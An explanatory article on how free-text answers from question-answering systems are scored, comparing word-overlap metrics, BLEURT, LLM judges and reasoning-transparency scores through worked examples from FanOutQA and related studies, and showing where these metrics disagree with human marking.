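# Scoring free-text answers with word-overlap, learned, LLM-judge and reasoning-transparency metrics: what each measures and where they disagree

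## What is being scored, and why use several metrics at once?

Researchers test question-answering systems on questions with known answers and count how many each system gets right. When the answers were short phrases, a program could mark them by comparing strings. Large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in their own sentences, and usually a person has to read an answer to tell whether it is right, which is slow and expensive. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 11,055 free-text answers to mark, far too many for expert reviewers.

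Automatic metrics are programs that turn an answer into a number. Many studies report several metrics, called a *metric set*, for the same answers, and the numbers often disagree. An example with one question and four answers shows why.

### One question, four answers

Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *FanOutQA*, gave the people writing questions for their dataset a simple specimen: what was the population of New York and Los Angeles in 1950? The *reference answer*, meaning the one that a dataset's authors recorded as correct, is 7891957 for New York and 1970358 for Los Angeles. A *candidate answer* is one that a system has returned and that somebody wants to score. Here are four invented candidates:

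- a paraphrase: "New York had 7.89 million people and Los Angeles 1.97 million."
- an incomplete answer: "New York: 7891957."
- a correct answer with a false addition: "New York: 7891957, Los Angeles: 1970358. Chicago was smaller than both cities." (Chicago had 3,620,962 inhabitants.)
- a wrong answer in the reference's own words: "New York: 1970358, Los Angeles: 7891957."

Most people would accept the paraphrase, reject the answer with swapped figures and disagree about the other two. No simple rule reproduces these judgments. Requiring an exact match with the reference fails all four answers. Requiring both reference figures passes the answer with swapped figures and the one with the false remark about Chicago, but fails the paraphrase. Requiring at least one of the figures fails only the paraphrase, which is the best of the four.

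Partial credit is the usual way out, and most partial-credit scores build on precision and recall. Both start from *tokens*, the words or word pieces into which a program splits a text for counting. In *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring method later work widely copied, the count ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and treats each answer as a bag of tokens, so that word order drops out. Three quantities follow:

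- precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the candidate
- recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on language models, uses F1 to score its own question-answering test.

The reference above has six tokens: new, york, 7891957, los, angeles, 1970358. The incomplete answer has three, and the reference contains all of them. Its precision is 3/3 = 1, its recall is 3/6 = 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. The same sums for all four candidates give:

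| Candidate | Tokens | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 11 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| False addition | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Swapped figures | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is close to the reverse of the order a person would choose. The paraphrase scores 0.47 only because it contains the names of the two cities, which it could have copied from the question. The incomplete answer and the false addition have the same F1 but opposite faults. Precision and recall distinguish them, since low recall means that something is missing and low precision means that something is extra. The extra material may still be true. Against the reference "Ottawa", the reply "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" has a precision of only 0.2. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for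 Question Answering* (2023) therefore also considers recall on its own, which does not penalise a long answer as long as it contains the reference tokens. However, recall also gives full marks to both the false addition and the swapped figures in the table.

Real systems produce the same kinds of cases as invented examples. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements of system answers to SQuAD questions. Asked whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university, one system answered in a full sentence that he never did. The reference was "no", and the F1 was 0. The answer "rain" scored 0.67 against "infrequent rain". On a question about complexity classes in computer science, "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different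 claim. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark for systems that search the web, give an example of a false addition to a correct answer, in which a reply names both Brazil and Italy as winner of the 1994 World Cup. Brazil won, and they count the reply as a failure.

Gupta and colleagues compute precision and recall over the items in a list of answers instead of over tokens, so precision measures how correct the list is and recall measures how complete it is. If each pairing of city and figure counts as one item, the swapped answer's score drops from 1 to 0, as it should. But a person or program must then make the hard judgement of whether "7.89 million" and "7891957" are the same item.

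### Two ways for a metric to be wrong

A metric makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an answer that people mark wrong, and a *false rejection* when it fails an answer that people mark right. They are worth counting separately because a single agreement rate doesn't show whether one kind of error is much more common than the other.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, an LLM and two people graded the same answers from another model, and their verdicts agreed 88.3% of the time. False rejections by the LLM made up 10.8% of all answers and false acceptances only 0.9%. The LLM therefore failed 15% of the answers that people thought right and passed about 3% of those they thought wrong. Many of its rejections may reflect a stricter standard more than mistakes, since the paper's typical case is an answer that is consistent with the facts but underspecified.

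A more lenient metric usually rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people marked 141 answers and judged 115 of them correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Twenty-six wrong answers are too few to estimate the false-acceptance rate precisely, but the increase is expected.

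The mix of false rejections and false acceptances matters most when a study compares systems. False rejections lower the score of whichever system's wording differs most from the reference, while false acceptances raise the score of a system that is fluent but wrong. Two metrics with equal error rates can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### What a score can aim at

Some of the disagreement between metrics arises because they measure different things, not because of error. They have at least four aims worth distinguishing.

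The commonest is agreement with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, describe the standard arrangement for an LLM that grades answers: it receives the question, the reference and the candidate, and returns a verdict on whether the candidate is correct with respect to that reference. Whether the reference is itself true does not come into it. One FanOutQA question asks for the ages of the five most followed people on Instagram, and the reference gives the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo as 38. That was right on 20 November 2023, the date of the Wikipedia copy behind the dataset. An answer with his present age would be true and would disagree with the reference. (Zhu and colleagues put the 2023 date into their prompts, which narrows the gap for anyone who uses the same prompts.)

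Whether an answer is true is a separate question from whether it agrees with the reference, and the two can differ widely. Feng and colleagues studied EVOUNA, a public collection of five systems' answers to factual questions, whose existing labels record agreement with the references. Their annotators ignored the references and looked up the facts. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are factually wrong. In this collection, agreement with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was true, but disagreement was rather weak evidence that it was false.

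An answer can be entirely true and still leave out half of what the question asked for, so completeness needs its own check. Some graders deliberately omit this check. *EmbGen* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models on collections of documents, has its LLM judge rate the correctness of what an answer states without penalizing omissions, and treats coverage separately. Bulian and colleagues had human raters record whether a candidate answer removed important information from the reference and, separately, whether it added anything misleading or superfluous. Raters skipped these questions when the candidate was plainly different from the reference or plainly as good. The scheme also gives full credit to a candidate that improves on the reference. Token F1 cannot do this because it treats the two texts symmetrically.

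The fourth aim is visible reasoning. A reader may want to see which facts and steps an answer rests on, and an answer can be correct even when some of those steps are unsupported. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check step-by-step reasoning from ten models against the documents the models were working from. Among the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The test set was deliberately limited to traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so this is not the rate for model reasoning in general. Pham and colleagues also distinguish two properties that are often confused under the word "transparent", which are whether the source documents support a step and whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer. A step can have either property without the other. Comparing an answer's text with a source or a reference provides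 evidence only about the first.

### Two studies and their metrics

Most of the worked examples below come from two published studies, because the second reused the first study's metrics and added to them.

FanOutQA is a dataset of "fan-out" questions, which require a system to find a list of things and then look up something about each. One asks which four Ivy League universities have the lowest endowments and how many Nobel laureates each has. The reference answer is Brown 11, Dartmouth 3, Cornell 62 and Columbia 103. Zhu and colleagues recruited 379 students at a US university to write the questions in one week in November 2023. Each question had to draw on at least five English Wikipedia articles, and its writer had to break it into sub-questions, each answerable from a single article. Filtering reduced 1,418 submissions to 1,034 questions, with 7,305 sub-questions covering 4,121 articles.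 The filters removed, among others, questions that a single article could answer in full, and an LLM flagged questions with no objective answer for people to review. The average question comes with about 172,000 tokens of evidence in seven documents.

The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists three forms of reference: a single value, a list, or a set of names with a value attached to each. The swapped-figures problem can arise in the last form. Systems answer the questions in three settings: closed-book, using only what they learned in training; open-book, where they can search Wikipedia; and evidence-provided, where they receive the relevant articles. The answers to 310 questions are public, and the other 724 questions, whose answers are not public, serve as a test set.

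Zhu and colleagues reported seven scores for each system: loose accuracy, strict accuracy, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BLEURT and the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge. They did not score how a system reached its answer. They could have compared its steps with the students' sub-questions, but a question may have several valid decompositions, and a system that used a different one would have lost marks unfairly.

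Kang, Shteingardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Conceptual Artificial Intelligence*, did score something like the route. They wrote 50 questions modelled on FanOutQA, all about how an informal rule of thumb in systems engineering becomes an accepted principle. A typical question asks which processes take the rule from one stage to a later one. The source text has only seven numbered steps, compared with thousands of articles for FanOutQA, and they present the work as a proof of concept. They compared a model given the plain text with the same model given a formal description of the process. They reported ten scores, seven under the same names as FanOutQA's, plus transparency precision, transparency recall and transparency F1. However, loose accuracy counts whole reference strings in FanOutQA and single tokens in the later study, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

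These scores fall into four families. Word-overlap scores (loose accuracy, strict accuracy and the three versions of ROUGE) count the words or strings that the candidate shares with the reference. Learned scores such as BLEURT come from a neural network trained to predict how a person would rate the candidate against the reference. An LLM judge takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and judges whether the candidate's factual content matches the reference's. Transparency scores compare the reasoning elements in the candidate, here processes, objects and states, with those in the reference.

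No family of metrics has replaced the others. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, a field that depends on knowing which answers are correct. Of these, 26 used LLM judges, 19 used overlap metrics, 14 used exact or fuzzy matching, and 11 used semantic-similarity scores. Among the 61 papers that used an automatic judge of any kind, 14 checked it against human marking. Without that check, reporting metrics from different families at least lets readers see where the metrics disagree. A gap between an overlap score and a judge's verdict is a good reason to read the answers.

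Using several metrics gives less protection than their number suggests. Five of FanOutQA's seven metrics count words or strings shared with the reference answer, so agreement among those five is closer to one piece of evidence than five. All ten scores in the later study use a reference answer. They reflect truth only to the extent that the reference is correct or the judge draws on its *parametric knowledge*, the facts it learned in training, which may not agree with the reference.

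## How are loose accuracy, strict accuracy, ROUGE and BLEURT computed?

Loose accuracy, strict accuracy, the three ROUGE scores and BLEURT all compare the candidate with the reference without using the question. They differ in what they count and in whether extra words lower the candidate's score. The scores also depend a lot on how the program cleans the text before comparing it, which papers tend to mention only briefly.

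### Cleaning the text

Scorers clean both texts before comparing them, because a raw comparison would treat "City" and "city" as different words. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a study of how to choose documents for a language model to read, follows the SQuAD convention of lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and articles, and collapsing repeated spaces.

Zhu and colleagues remove more than this before computing loose and strict accuracy. They *lemmatize* both texts, reducing each word to its dictionary form, so that "cities" becomes "city". They also delete punctuation and *stop words*, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "to". Kang and colleagues use the same three operations.

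These choices can determine a score. *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well language models recall lists of facts, only lowercases the texts and tidies the spacing of the reference. A candidate that gives New York's population as "7,891,957" therefore does not contain the reference "7891957", though it would if the scorer deleted commas.

Heavier cleaning can cause errors too, because it can delete negations. Standard lists of English stop words include "not" and "no", as does the default list in spaCy, the open-source language library that FanOutQA's scoring package needs for its evaluations. A scorer that deletes every word on such a list reduces "does not change" to "change".

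### Loose and strict accuracy in FanOutQA

Call the list of cleaned reference strings R and the cleaned candidate g. Zhu and colleagues then define:

- loose accuracy = number of strings in R that occur somewhere in g ÷ number of strings in R
- strict accuracy = 1 if loose accuracy is 1, and 0 otherwise

Loose accuracy is the share of a question's reference strings that the candidate answer contains, averaged over questions. Strict accuracy is the share of questions for which the candidate answer contains every reference string.

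Each reference string counts in full or not at all. One FanOutQA question, which asks for the area of Ann Arbor without naming the city, has the reference "73.35 sq km". A candidate that gives "73.35 square kilometres" does not contain that string, so it scores 0. Another question asks where in Bordeaux growers mostly plant each of five grape varieties. The reference for Merlot is "Saint-Emilion and Pomerol", and a candidate with "Pomerol and Saint-Emilion" gets no credit for it because the words are in a different order. The strings themselves can appear in the candidate in any order.

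The definition starts from a list of strings, but many FanOutQA answers are sets of names with values attached, which Zhu and colleagues store as dictionaries in their scoring package. Their paper does not explain how a dictionary becomes the list R. There are at least three ways to do it, and they give different loose scores to the four invented answers about New York and Los Angeles:

| What counts as one reference string | Paraphrase | Incomplete | False addition | Swapped figures |
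|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each city and each figure (4 strings) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each figure (2 strings) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each city joined to its figure (2 strings) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If cities and figures count separately, a candidate earns half marks for repeating the two city names from the question. *ListQA* counts names and values separately. One of its references pairs four years with four song titles, and a candidate with two correct pairs and the other two missing scores 4 out of 8. Joining each name to its value would catch the swapped figures, but would also fail a correct table that printed all the cities in one row and all the figures in the next. Anyone reimplementing loose accuracy for dictionary answers should therefore state which rule they use.

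The formula also does not specify whether a match must respect word boundaries. In the question about Nobel laureates at Ivy League universities, the reference value is 3 for Dartmouth and 103 for Columbia. A plain character search finds "3" inside "103", so a candidate with the right number for Columbia would also get credit for Dartmouth's, even if it left that number out.

No version of the rule penalises extra material, and strict accuracy penalises only omissions. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, which of the five best-selling video games does not feature physical combat. It answered "Minecraft", but the reference answer is "Tetris". If it had listed all five games, both loose and strict accuracy would have been 1, because the text would have contained "Tetris". "Not Tetris" would also score 1.

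Strict accuracy also becomes harder to satisfy as the reference list gets longer. Suppose a system finds each string independently with probability 0.8. Its expected loose accuracy is 0.8 for a list of any length, but its expected strict accuracy is 0.8 to the power of the number of strings, which is 0.33 for five strings and 0.11 for ten. Real hits are not independent, since a system that has found the right article tends to get several items from it, but strict accuracy still falls as the list grows. Two datasets with the same loose score can therefore have very different strict scores because one has longer lists.

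### The same two names in the Neuro-Conceptual AI study

Kang and colleagues use the names loose accuracy and strict accuracy for a different calculation. Their unit is the token:

- loose accuracy = number of reference tokens that also occur in the candidate ÷ number of reference tokens
- strict accuracy = loose accuracy to the power 1.5

The loose score is token recall after cleaning. The paper describes the strict score only as a "non-linear weighting" with a parameter k = 1.5 and gives no formula. Raising the loose score to the power 1.5 matches every example for which the paper prints both scores: 0.286 loose and 0.153 strict, and 0.778 loose and 0.686 strict.

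Judging from the printed scores, each distinct word also seems to count only once, however often the reference repeats it. For example, one reference uses "tested", "refined" and "pattern" twice each and has twelve distinct words after cleaning. The candidate's loose score is 0.417, which is 5/12 rounded.

With a share of 0.8, the two definitions of strict accuracy could hardly be further apart:

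| Share found (loose accuracy) | Strict accuracy, string version | Strict accuracy, token version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

FanOutQA's strict accuracy is 1 if an answer contains everything in the reference and 0 otherwise. The token version instead raises the loose score to the power 1.5, which gives slightly less partial credit than the loose score does. A higher loose score always gives a higher token-based strict score, so for single answers the strict score adds no information. It can change the order of two systems' averages, because the power rule rewards a system whose loose scores are uneven. A system that scores 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half averages 0.8 loose and 0.73 strict, while a system that scores 0.8 throughout averages 0.72 strict. For the same reason, raising an average loose score to the power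 1.5 doesn't give the average strict score. Kang and colleagues' better system averaged 0.858 loose, which would convert to 0.795, but its actual strict average was 0.806.

The loose scores differ as well. If the reference is "73.35 sq km" and a candidate wrongly says "90 sq km", FanOutQA's loose accuracy is 0 because the string is absent. The token version gives 0.67 loose and 0.54 strict because two of the three tokens are present, even though the only informative one is wrong. The token version is fairer to "Pomerol and Saint-Emilion", which gets full marks from it and none from the string version, because it ignores token order.

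"Strict" had a different meaning in the question-answering evaluations held around 2000 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which is run by NIST, the US standards agency. At TREC-9, a system returned a short text together with a document, and a human assessor judged whether the text was correct and whether the document supported it. The strict evaluation counted a correct but unsupported response as wrong, and the lenient evaluation counted it as correct. A complete, correctly worded answer could therefore fail the strict evaluation if the document did not support it. FanOutQA's strict accuracy would count the same answer as correct, because it does not depend on any document.

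### How far apart the two FanOutQA scores can be

Recent results show how much the choice between loose and strict accuracy affects the impression a system makes. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNav*, compared three ways of letting a language model search a collection of documents. DCI gives the model direct access to the raw files. DR-DCI builds a working set of documents for each question as the search goes on. AtlasNav, their own system, draws up a map of the whole collection in advance. They ran all three on the 310 public FanOutQA questions, with a collection of 1,594 documents:

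| System | Loose (%) | Strict (%) | Questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 79.65 | 39.35 | 122 |
| DR-DCI | 81.42 | 44.19 | 137 |
| AtlasNav | 80.10 | 40.32 | 125 |

The last column follows from the strict percentages. DR-DCI found about four-fifths of the reference strings but gave a complete answer to fewer than half of the questions. The strict score is low because a FanOutQA answer is usually a list, and one missing item makes it fail. Guo and colleagues similarly say that the evidence is relatively easy to find in a collection this small, and that the hard part is reading, retaining and combining many items.

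Loose and strict accuracy together give the average share of strings a system found in the questions it did not complete. A completed question contributes 1 to the loose average, so the rest of that average comes from the incomplete questions. For DR-DCI, the share is (0.814 − 0.442) ÷ (1 − 0.442), or 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.67 for AtlasNav and 0.66 for DCI, so the three systems' scores differ almost entirely because of how many questions each completed. DR-DCI and AtlasNav differ by 12 questions out of 310, and chance could explain a good part of that gap.

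Guo and colleagues report a strict accuracy of 44% for DR-DCI, but applying the power rule from the Neuro-Conceptual AI study to the same loose scores would give at least 73%. A reader who knew only the label "strict accuracy" would draw opposite conclusions from the two figures.

The scores have also risen since 2024, though the set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. The highest strict accuracy that Zhu and colleagues reported for a model was 0.215, for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 when it received the relevant articles. Its loose accuracy was 0.653, so the gap between the two was already more than 40 points.

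### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 as a way of comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Three of its variants are in both metric sets:

- ROUGE-1 counts single words that the two texts share.
- ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and counts its words.

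Each variant has a precision, a recall and an F1. The first section's table shows how to calculate them for ROUGE-1. ROUGE-2 applies the same calculation to pairs of adjacent words, and a text with n words has n − 1 pairs. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it appears in the reference, so a candidate cannot gain by saying "Tetris" ten times. Lin emphasized recall, which the R in ROUGE stands for. The FanOutQA package returns all three numbers for each variant, and Zhu and colleagues report the F1.

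The variants score the New York and Los Angeles answers differently. In the table, the reference is "New York: 7891957, Los Angeles: 1970358", the ROUGE scores are F1, and the scores for the string version are based on the assumption that each city and each figure is a separate string.

| Candidate | Loose / strict, string version | Loose / strict, token version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
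| Paraphrase | 0.5 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.5 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| False addition | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Swapped figures | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Only ROUGE-2 scores the answer with swapped figures below the incomplete answer and the one with a false addition. The swap leaves two of the five word pairs intact, "new york" and "los angeles". ROUGE-2 also gives the paraphrase its lowest score, because rewording a sentence breaks up its word pairs as much as getting the figures wrong does.

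Sensitivity to order can also make ROUGE-L score a wrong answer above a correct one when the answer is a list with values attached. The reference for the Ivy League question is "Brown 11, Dartmouth 3, Cornell 62, Columbia 103", and the question does not ask for any particular order. A candidate that lists the same four pairs backwards, starting with "Columbia 103", is therefore correct. Its ROUGE-1 is 1 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.57, but its ROUGE-L is only 0.25, because the longest sequence the two lists share in the same order is a single pair. Another candidate, "Brown 103, Dartmouth 62, Cornell 3, Columbia 11", keeps the universities in the reference's order but gives every one the wrong number. Its ROUGE-1 is also 1 and its ROUGE-2 is 0, but its ROUGE-L is 0.5.

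In practice, answer length has a larger effect than any of this. Suppose the reference has four words and a 40-word answer repeats them exactly. Recall is 4/4 = 1, precision is 4/40 = 0.1, and ROUGE-1 is 2 × 1 × 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.18. ROUGE-L is the same and ROUGE-2 is 0.14. Loose accuracy is 1 in both versions.

A candidate of m words can have a ROUGE-1 of at most 2n ÷ (n + m) against a shorter reference of n words. It reaches this maximum when it contains all n words. For a four-word reference, the maximum is 0.67 for an eight-word candidate, 0.5 for twelve words and 0.18 for forty, whether the extra words are true or false. Zhu and colleagues told the models to output only the answer, with one list item per line, but many models still had high recall and low precision, which lowered their F1.

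Two answers from the Neuro-Conceptual AI study illustrate all of these scores. The question is how a heuristic (a rule of thumb) moves from the state "effectiveness validated" to "principle". The reference answer is: "Heuristic changes from effectiveness validated to principle through Theoretical Baking and Consensus Building." ("Baking" is the dataset's spelling of "Backing".) Cleaning the reference leaves nine words.

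The model that worked from the formal description named both processes and added the state each one leads to. Its answer has 15 words after cleaning, including all nine reference words. Loose and strict accuracy are both 1. ROUGE-1 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 9/15, so its F1 is 0.75. ROUGE-L is also 0.75 and ROUGE-2 is 0.64.

The answer from the model given the plain text includes only consensus building, with an added clause about accumulated evidence and community agreement. Its 16 cleaned words include seven of the nine reference words, so it gets a loose accuracy of 0.778, a strict accuracy of 0.686 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.56. The loose accuracy is high for an answer that omits one of the two processes the question asked for. Five of the seven matched words, "heuristic", "change", "effectiveness", "validate" and "principle", were already in the question.

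These ROUGE figures assume that the text is cleaned before its words are counted. With the stop words left in, the more complete answer's ROUGE-1 would be 0.63 instead of 0.75. Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning only for loose and strict accuracy. ROUGE scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the papers all cite Lin.

Cleaning can also remove a negation. If the candidate is "Heuristic does not change from effectiveness validated to principle through Theoretical Baking and Consensus Building", it contradicts the reference sentence above. Cleaning removes "does" and "not", which leaves the same nine words in the same order as the cleaned reference, so loose accuracy, strict accuracy and all three ROUGE scores are 1. If the stop words stayed in, ROUGE-1 would fall only to 0.93, because word-overlap scores give "not" the same weight as any other word.

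### BLEURT

Thibault Sellam, Dipanjan Das and Ankur Parikh of Google introduced BLEURT in 2020. They wanted a score that could recognise a good paraphrase, and they trained its neural network in three stages.

BLEURT starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. BERT takes the reference and the candidate together and produces a list of numbers that represents the pair, and one further layer turns those numbers into a single score. At this stage the score is meaningless because the network has not yet been trained on any ratings.

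The second stage is pre-training on artificial examples. Human ratings are expensive, and a network trained on a few thousand of them would do badly on text unlike its training data. Sellam, Das and Parikh therefore took sentences from Wikipedia and made millions of altered copies. They hid some words and used BERT to fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, or deleted words at random. This produced pairs of sentences with varying degrees of similarity.

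Existing programs, not human raters, labeled these pairs, and the network learned to predict all the labels at once. Some labels were the pair's scores on other metrics, namely ROUGE, BLEU (an overlap score from machine translation) and BERTscore, which compares words by their representations inside a BERT model. Others estimated the probability that a translation system would turn one sentence into the other by way of a foreign language. A classifier supplied the probabilities that one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The last label recorded whether the altered copy was made by translating the original sentence into another language and back.

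The third stage is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples of the real task. The examples came from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, where people had rated how well a system's translation conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. Training minimized the squared difference between the network's score and the human rating.

BLEURT's network processes every word of both texts, so it can respond to negation and word order, and training on contradiction labels may have helped it learn to do so. Whether it responds to a particular "not" has to be tested. BLEURT was also trained partly to predict ROUGE and BLEU scores, so it is not a fully independent check on the overlap scores.

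Some of BLEURT's limits follow from its design. It doesn't take the question as input, so it has to compare "no" with a full-sentence denial without knowing what was asked. BERT reads at most 512 word pieces, shared between the reference and the candidate, so the end of a very long answer may not affect the score. The output is a single number, which doesn't show which item in a list is wrong. The ratings used to train it come from translation, where the two texts are usually sentences of similar length and content, unlike a five-item dictionary and a paragraph of explanation.

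### Why a BLEURT score is not a percentage

A loose accuracy of 0.44 means that, on average, the candidates contained 44% of the reference strings. BLEURT scores can't be read as proportions, because the model predicts a rating on the arbitrary scale of its training ratings. The WMT organisers standardised each rater's marks, so that an average translation scored near 0 and a poor one was negative, and early BLEURT models often gave negative scores. The FanOutQA package uses BLEURT-20, a later, multilingual release whose scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, though the calculation doesn't restrict them to that range. Scores from different BLEURT versions aren't comparable.

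Similar loose accuracy and BLEURT scores don't mean that the two metrics agree. In FanOutQA, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B had a loose accuracy of 0.440 and a BLEURT score of 0.441 without access to documents. When it had to search Wikipedia, its loose accuracy fell to 0.390, but its BLEURT score was 0.443. Average BLEURT scores in the main results range only from 0.338 to 0.581, so a difference of 0.05 is large. The lowest average belongs to GPT-3.5-turbo in the search setting, where it found 15.5% of the reference strings, so a system that misses most of the reference strings can still score about a third on BLEURT.

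Both studies report average BLEURT scores, which may be enough for comparing systems on the same questions. Judging whether a single answer is right, or counting false acceptances and false rejections, requires a threshold, a score above which an answer passes. BLEURT does not come with one, so researchers have to choose it. Kang and colleagues report BLEURT scores from 0.370 to 0.808 for 20 answers, ten from each of their systems. A threshold of 0.4 passes 19 of these answers (95%), 0.5 passes 11 (55%) and 0.6 passes 4 (20%), so an accuracy calculated from BLEURT depends on the threshold chosen.

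The usual remedy is to have people mark a sample of answers and pick the threshold that best reproduces their marks. The sample must come from the same dataset, because the length and style of the references shift the scores, and it must be scored with the same version of BLEURT. The threshold sets the balance between false acceptances and false rejections, so two papers that use the same model with different thresholds can report opposite faults in it.

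## Why can a fluent, correct answer score poorly on word overlap?

A correct answer scores lower on word overlap if it words the fact differently from the reference, adds to it, or gives a right answer that the reference doesn't list. Finding out how often this happens requires reading the answers. The best-known study to do so dates from 2023, when LLMs were starting to replace systems trained to return short phrases.

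### Twelve systems marked by hand

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, randomly sampled 301 questions from the test set of NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions with short reference answers. They gathered answers from 12 systems. Ten were trained for question answering and searched Wikipedia for evidence. The other two used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from shortly before ChatGPT, which answered from memory. The zero-shot prompt contained no examples, and the few-shot prompt contained 64 sample questions with their answers.

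The 12 systems produced 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers marked each one right or wrong with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled those. Five of the systems show the pattern (all figures are percentages):

| System | Exact match | F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
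|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² (trained) | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| FiD-KD (trained) | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR (trained) | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if, after cleaning, it is identical to one of the listed references. Zero-shot InstructGPT ranked last of the 12 systems by exact match, with 12.6%, but human judges gave it 71.4%, level with one of the best trained systems. Few-shot InstructGPT, which was given 64 examples, ranked second from last by exact match and first by human judgement. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human score by only 4, so most of what it learned from them was to answer in the style of the references.

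Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing the number of system pairs they put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. Exact match ordered 39 of them as people did and 24 the other way, with three ties, for a tau of 0.23. F1 reached 0.37, BEM 0.70, the InstructGPT judge 0.75 and the GPT-4 judge 0.79.

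The two InstructGPT systems account for most of exact match's poor performance. Among only the ten trained systems, the same accuracy figures give a tau of 0.66 for exact match and 0.92 for the InstructGPT judge. So exact match was a tolerable guide when every system answered in the same terse style, but became unreliable when two systems did not.

### Why correct answers failed to match

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

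| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List questions | 20.6% | "The United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, which the references do not include |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date of the 50th star on the US flag |
| Faulty data | 14% | The reference gives Mexico's largest ethnic group as K'iche', and the right answer is Mestizos |

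The first group includes many answers that contain the reference word for word. When asked for a year, one system replied "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", and the reference was "1995". FanOutQA's loose accuracy would give this sentence full marks, but ROUGE-1 would give it 0.22. Both metrics fail on Ambedkar's initials, because the full string is missing and the shared surname earns only 0.33 on ROUGE-1.

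Faulty data is a different kind of failure that includes wrong references and ambiguous questions, such as when the next episode of a television series will air. A metric that only compares the candidate with the reference cannot correct for either. The markers in this study could look up the facts, so their scores measure whether an answer is true. Part of the gap between 12.6% and 71.4% therefore reflects the difference between matching a reference and being right.

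Extra words are the easiest cause to demonstrate because an experimenter can add or remove them. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with three different prompts on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. The model's average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9% depending on the prompt, and the highest score came from a prompt that asked for terse answers. By comparison, the F1 scores of all ten trained systems in the 2023 study are within about 10 points of one another.

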